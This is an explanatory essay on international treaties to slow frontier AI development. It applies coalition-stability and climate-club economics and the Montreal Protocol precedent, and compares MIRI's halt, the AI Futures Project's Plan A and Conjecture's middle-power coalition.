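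If the United States and China both joined, the next developer might be a year or two behind. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up a couple of years into a joint American and Chinese pause. They are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence. The formula gives a similar result. A developer 18 months behind would catch up with a paused frontier in 18 months if it copied nothing, and in 30 months if 40% of its progress was spillover.

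Middle powers could not slow frontier AI development by restricting only their own companies, because the frontier developers are based elsewhere. They would have to persuade or force the United States and China to join.

### Why treaties tend to stay small

A coalition that passes the test also has to hold together. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem for pollution in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No world government can force countries to keep a treaty, so a treaty lasts only if no member would gain by leaving. Barrett found that such a treaty can attract many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation. Otherwise few countries join, and in one version of the model no more than three do, however many countries there are.

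A simplified example shows why. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and each one that holds back loses 4 units but provides a benefit of 1.5 units to every country, including itself. No country would hold back alone, because it would lose 4 and gain only 1.5. If two held back, each would gain 3, still less than the 4 it loses. If three did, each would gain 4.5 and come out ahead by 0.5.

If one of the three left, the other two would no longer find restraint worthwhile and would stop too, so the country that left would lose its 0.5. A fourth country has no reason to join, because it gains 4.5 without restraining itself and would gain only 2 if it joined. The coalition therefore stays at three, even though each country would gain 11 if all ten took part.

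If each country's restraint is worth only 0.55 to the others, it takes eight members to make restraint worthwhile. The stable coalition is therefore much larger, but it can achieve little.

| Benefit of one country's restraint to each country | Stable coalition | Total gain | Total gain if all ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 countries | 33 | 110 |
| 0.55 | 8 countries | 12 | 15 |

Free riding describes defection from a climate treaty better than defection from an AI treaty. A country that leaves a climate treaty still benefits from everyone else's cuts. But a country close to the AI frontier can't leave an AI treaty and keep the safety that the others' limits provide, because its own developers could then push the frontier forward. It might still leave because it hopes to win the race or doubts the danger.

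Free-riding is a more serious problem among countries that are far behind. A coalition would ask them to pay for inspections, turn down profitable chip sales and join in sanctions, and each would be about as safe if it left this work to others. MIRI points out in a separate article on incomplete membership that monitoring outsiders costs the most at the start, when there are many outsiders to watch and few members to share the cost. This would be hardest on small countries, since the cost is large relative to their economies and they have smaller intelligence services to build on.

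A country outside a treaty can also weaken it without building a frontier model. MIRI warns that members could secretly move research to such a country, and that a few researchers who emigrated could greatly help a project there. Its proposed treaty would therefore forbid members' citizens to fund, supervise or teach banned research anywhere.

### Trade penalties

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a way to keep countries from free-riding on others' emissions cuts. Members of a club would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a small tariff on all imports from non-members. The paper's model divides the world into 15 regions, each of which joins only if that makes it better off. Without tariffs, the regions cut emissions hardly more than they would have separately. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2% was enough to get every region to join. At $100 a tonne,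 even a 10% tariff was too low to sustain a large club, because staying out saved regions more than the tariff cost them.

Tariffs have a similar effect in the ten-country example. A country that stays out avoids the cost of 4 but loses the 1.5 that its own restraint would have brought it, so it comes out 2.5 ahead. Suppose each member can impose a penalty of 0.5 on each outsider. A club of three can impose only 1.5, so no other country joins, but a club of six can impose 3, which makes every remaining country better off joining. Countries that would ignore a small club may therefore join a larger one, which is a good reason for a treaty to take effect only once enough of them have signed.

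Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. That is optimistic for a dispute with China, which responded to an American ownership rule in 2025 with controls on rare earths. If an outsider can hurt the members as much as they hurt it, some members may decide that the club does them more harm than good.

#### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combined restrictions on trade with a threshold for taking effect. At least 11 parties had to ratify it, and they had to account for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals in 1986. In practice, the treaty couldn't start without the United States and most of western Europe, so a country that ratified early didn't have to worry about cutting back while the largest users carried on.

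Once the treaty was in force, members had a year to stop importing the chemicals from non-members. Later rules also banned exports to non-members and imports of some products that contained the chemicals. A country outside the treaty could keep trading if it showed that it met the limits. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to pay those countries' additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty.

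A treaty threshold of two-thirds of AI computing would be too low, because the United States has about three quarters and could meet it without China. The threshold would need to be above 85% to require both countries to take part.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar trade restriction, called a Secure Chips Agreement. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. This would put strong pressure on countries that buy their chips from abroad, such as France or the United Arab Emirates. It would put much less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, or on China, which was turning away American chips in 2026 to protect its own industry.

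Limiting ozone-depleting chemicals was also easier than limiting AI models would be. Chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes, and the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the United States would gain far more than it spent even if no other country cut its use. An AI company under a cap can keep selling its old models, but it has no substitute for a successor model.

### Three designs for a treaty

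Researchers have proposed several treaties that combine limits on AI with rewards and penalties. Scher and colleagues drafted one for MIRI that would halt progress towards superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a slower path called Plan A, in which the United States and China develop AI under joint supervision. In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), the London AI company Conjecture proposed that other countries act first.

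| | MIRI's halt | Plan A | Conjecture's coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| First members | United States and China | United States and China | Countries with at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its people |
| Limit | No training above 10²⁴ calculations, and inspectors' approval above 10²² | A shared ceiling on capability that rises over time | Red lines for dangerous AI research |
| Reward for joining | Access to chips and supervised computing | Local data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth | Trade with other members |
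| If the United States or China refuses | The founding coalition fails | The deal fails, though the United States can slow down alone for a time | Growing trade penalties, up to full isolation |

#### MIRI's halt

MIRI's limit is much stricter than the rate caps that AI companies have discussed. Its ban would start at a hundredth of the training compute at which China's draft export controls begin to cover a model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as much training as MIRI's limit would allow. People could keep using existing models but not give them more than 10²³ calculations of further training.

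To enforce this, each country would have 120 days to move any group of more than 16 H100 chips into a monitored data centre. Sixteen chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A hobbyist could therefore own a few chips without supervision but could not easily train a forbidden model on them.

Scher and colleagues also want to ban research into better training methods, though they acknowledge that banning research is normally a bad idea. Their reason is that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a permitted training run could match one that uses a hundred times as much computing today.

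The United States and China would run the treaty through a council in which both had to agree to any new measure. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each training run above 10²² calculations. Members could buy chips freely from one another but would normally not sell them to outsiders. MIRI also suggests banning imports of AI services from countries outside the treaty and helping poorer members with the costs.

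If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members would start with sanctions and could escalate to cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. This might restrain a small country, but it is hard to see how it would work against the United States or China. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips. If China refused, the United States could force it to comply only by threatening to attack a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues mention a partial answer, which is to let each country permanently disable the other's chips remotely, but both would have to accept that before either wanted to leave.

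They wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Their plan therefore starts with smaller steps, such as direct lines between officials and advance notice of large training runs, and works up to the treaty.

#### Plan A

Plan A calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China within a deal among all major powers, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). AI would still advance, but over a longer period. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Axios that the dangerous stage of development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". In the plan's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

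Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the plan, says the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would then use sales records to trace existing chips and move them to data centres where each side could inspect the other's work. Existing companies would keep training models there, and both countries would raise the permitted level of capability at the same time. When AI matched the best human experts, they would hold capability at that level for about ten years and use the AI to work on alignment before going further.

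The plan gives China a reason to join that most proposals for a slowdown do not. China is behind, so a shared ceiling would let it draw level with the United States. The United States would be giving up its lead, and its government would have to believe that the danger justified this. The scenario assumes that it does, since it is a story in which American leaders make only good decisions.

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. If China had 15% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 and hid the remaining 1.5% of its share, it would have the equivalent of 45,000 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, these could complete a training run of 10²⁶ calculations in a little over two months. The Project calculates that a hidden effort like this would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is partly why the plan doesn't try to hold AI back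 for longer. The calculation depends on how quickly algorithms improve, and the plan would make them easier to copy by having companies publish their frontier research for outsiders to check.

A long slowdown would also be dangerous because the two countries would have large numbers of chips serving customers, and could switch them all to research at once if the deal collapsed. AI might then advance faster than if there had never been a deal. To discourage this, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which both sides would lose their chips if the deal collapsed.

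Critics doubt that the two governments could run such a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan details how the two countries would watch each other's chips, but not how they would decide what to do with those chips. This matters most when they must agree whether to raise the ceiling. If either could veto an increase, China could hold back American companies indefinitely, and if neither could, the ceiling would not bind anyone. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan assumes each country would gain the other's strengths, with the United States suddenly able to direct its industry as China does and China opening itself to independent auditors.

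Other countries would follow the rules in return for a share of the benefits, but would have little say. Astral Codex Ten calls their participation a nice gesture but not strictly necessary. Friedman disagrees, because Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have bargaining power. Plan A can't control the supply of new chips without TSMC and ASML, so the governments of Taiwan and the Netherlands could ask for much more than observer status.

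#### Middle powers first

Conjecture's proposal is the only one of the three that starts without the United States or China. Its members would agree on red lines for AI research and on the penalty for crossing each one. Penalties would escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. They would all act at the same time so that no single country bore all the retaliation.

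The agreement would not take effect until its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The European Union and India would together meet both thresholds. Without India, the population threshold would be much harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada have more than a quarter of the world's GDP but only about 9% of its people, so they would need several large countries, such as Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan, to join.

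These thresholds measure how much a coalition buys and sells, but not how much AI development depends on it. A coalition of the EU and India would include ASML, but not TSMC or the Korean companies that make memory for AI chips. The United States could also retaliate against ASML, which depends on American parts. A smaller group that included Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could do more damage to a frontier developer, although these countries depend heavily on the United States for their defence.

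Conjecture hopes that the coalition would grow until each superpower feared that the other might join and leave it isolated. But the United States could pressure members separately, offering one a trade deal and threatening another with the loss of military protection. Each departure would make it harder for the rest to stay. Conjecture also accepts that its penalties would become less effective over time. A government that believed it was about to build superintelligence might put up with almost any temporary loss.

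Many middle powers may prefer a different bargain. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting …* advises liberal democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to help the United States beat China, and to use its reliance on them as leverage to protect their own position. A country that took this advice would keep supplying the American companies that Conjecture wants it to restrain. The Netherlands, for example, could not promise the United States a steady supply of chipmaking machines while threatening to cut off that supply.
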